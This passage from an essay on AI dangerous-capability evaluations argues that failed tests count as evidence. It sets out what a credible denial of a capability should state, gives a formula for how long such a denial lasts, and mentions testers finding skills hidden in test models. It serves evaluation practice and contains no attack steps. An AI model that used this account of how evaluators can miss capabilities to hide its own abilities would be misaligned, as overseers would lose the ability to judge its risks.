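If success on a test would make people more worried about a model, failure must make them less worried, at least slightly. Let $C$ mean that the model has the capacity. The probability of $C$ before the test is an average of its two possible values afterwards:

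$$P(C) = P(C \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(C \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

If passing a test raises the probability that a model has a capability, failing it must lower that probability. A critic who would be alarmed by a pass therefore has to count a failure as some evidence that the model lacks the capability, though only weak evidence if capable models often fail the test.

Null results can also add up to strong evidence. Hardly anyone worries that GPT-2 will hack into a power station, though no proof rules it out. OpenAI published the model's parameters in 2019, so people have had years to fine-tune it and build tools around it. People are confident that it can't carry out such an attack partly because it fails at much easier tasks.

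A model that can't complete any part of an attack is probably further from being dangerous than one that completes every part but the last. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might learn missing skills from information in its prompt, so weak results on the parts don't prove that it is incapable. Testers can check this by supplying the information and repeating the test.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a null result could rule out misuse if testers are better than any likely attacker at finding a model's abilities. If null results never counted, developers would also have no reason to pay for a good test, since a careful test that found no danger would earn them no more credit than a careless one.

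### What a defensible denial states

A denial covers conditions that nobody has tested, so readers need enough detail to judge how far the evidence reaches. Barrett and colleagues list what a developer should disclose, including the exact model, the prompts and tools, the way it chose its thresholds, and the evidence that would overturn its conclusion. The mistakes described earlier suggest six essentials. Recent documents contain examples of most of them:

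| What to state | Mistake it helps to prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Applying a result to a different model | METR identified the early version of Mythos 5.2 that it had tested |
| Conditions | Treating failure without tools or reasoning as inability | METR tested Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible |
| Elicitation effort | Taking a brief attempt for the best possible one | METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days |
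| Margin | Overlooking ability that testers missed or that arrives soon | DeepMind's alert thresholds |
| Expiry date | Repeating a denial after it has gone out of date | DeepMind's limit of four months |
| What would refute it | Explaining away every new success | Mowshowitz asked for this and did not find it |

A developer's argument can also expire when the model changes. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) sets conditions under which its argument about Claude Opus 4 would cover a later model. It concludes that Opus 4.1 met them and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

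The expiry date follows from the margin and the speed of progress. Suppose that a developer measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that its best model can reliably complete. Let $L$ be the length in the tests, $e$ the factor by which better elicitation might raise it, and $D$ the length at which the ability becomes dangerous. If the length doubles every $d$ months, a claim about the developer's best models holds for

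$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{eL}\right)$$

months. If the model completes 15-minute tasks, better elicitation might double that, and one-hour tasks would be dangerous, the claim lasts for exactly one doubling. At AISI's estimate of November 2025, that would be eight months. At its estimate of February 2026, it would be 4.7 months. If better elicitation could raise the length fourfold instead, the claim has already expired. The formula assumes steady growth, so it offers no protection against the sudden jump that worries Mowshowitz. A developer can guard against that by testing every new model before using it and by repeating the tests when important new tools appear.

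A complete denial might read like this: "The 3 March version of the model, with internet access and a code editor, failed all 400 attempts on our network. Ten specialists spent six weeks on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Using the same methods, they found nine of the ten skills that another team had hidden in test models. We will repeat the tests by 3 July, or sooner if a new scaffold raises the model's scores on easier networks. One unaided success on this network would show we were wrong."
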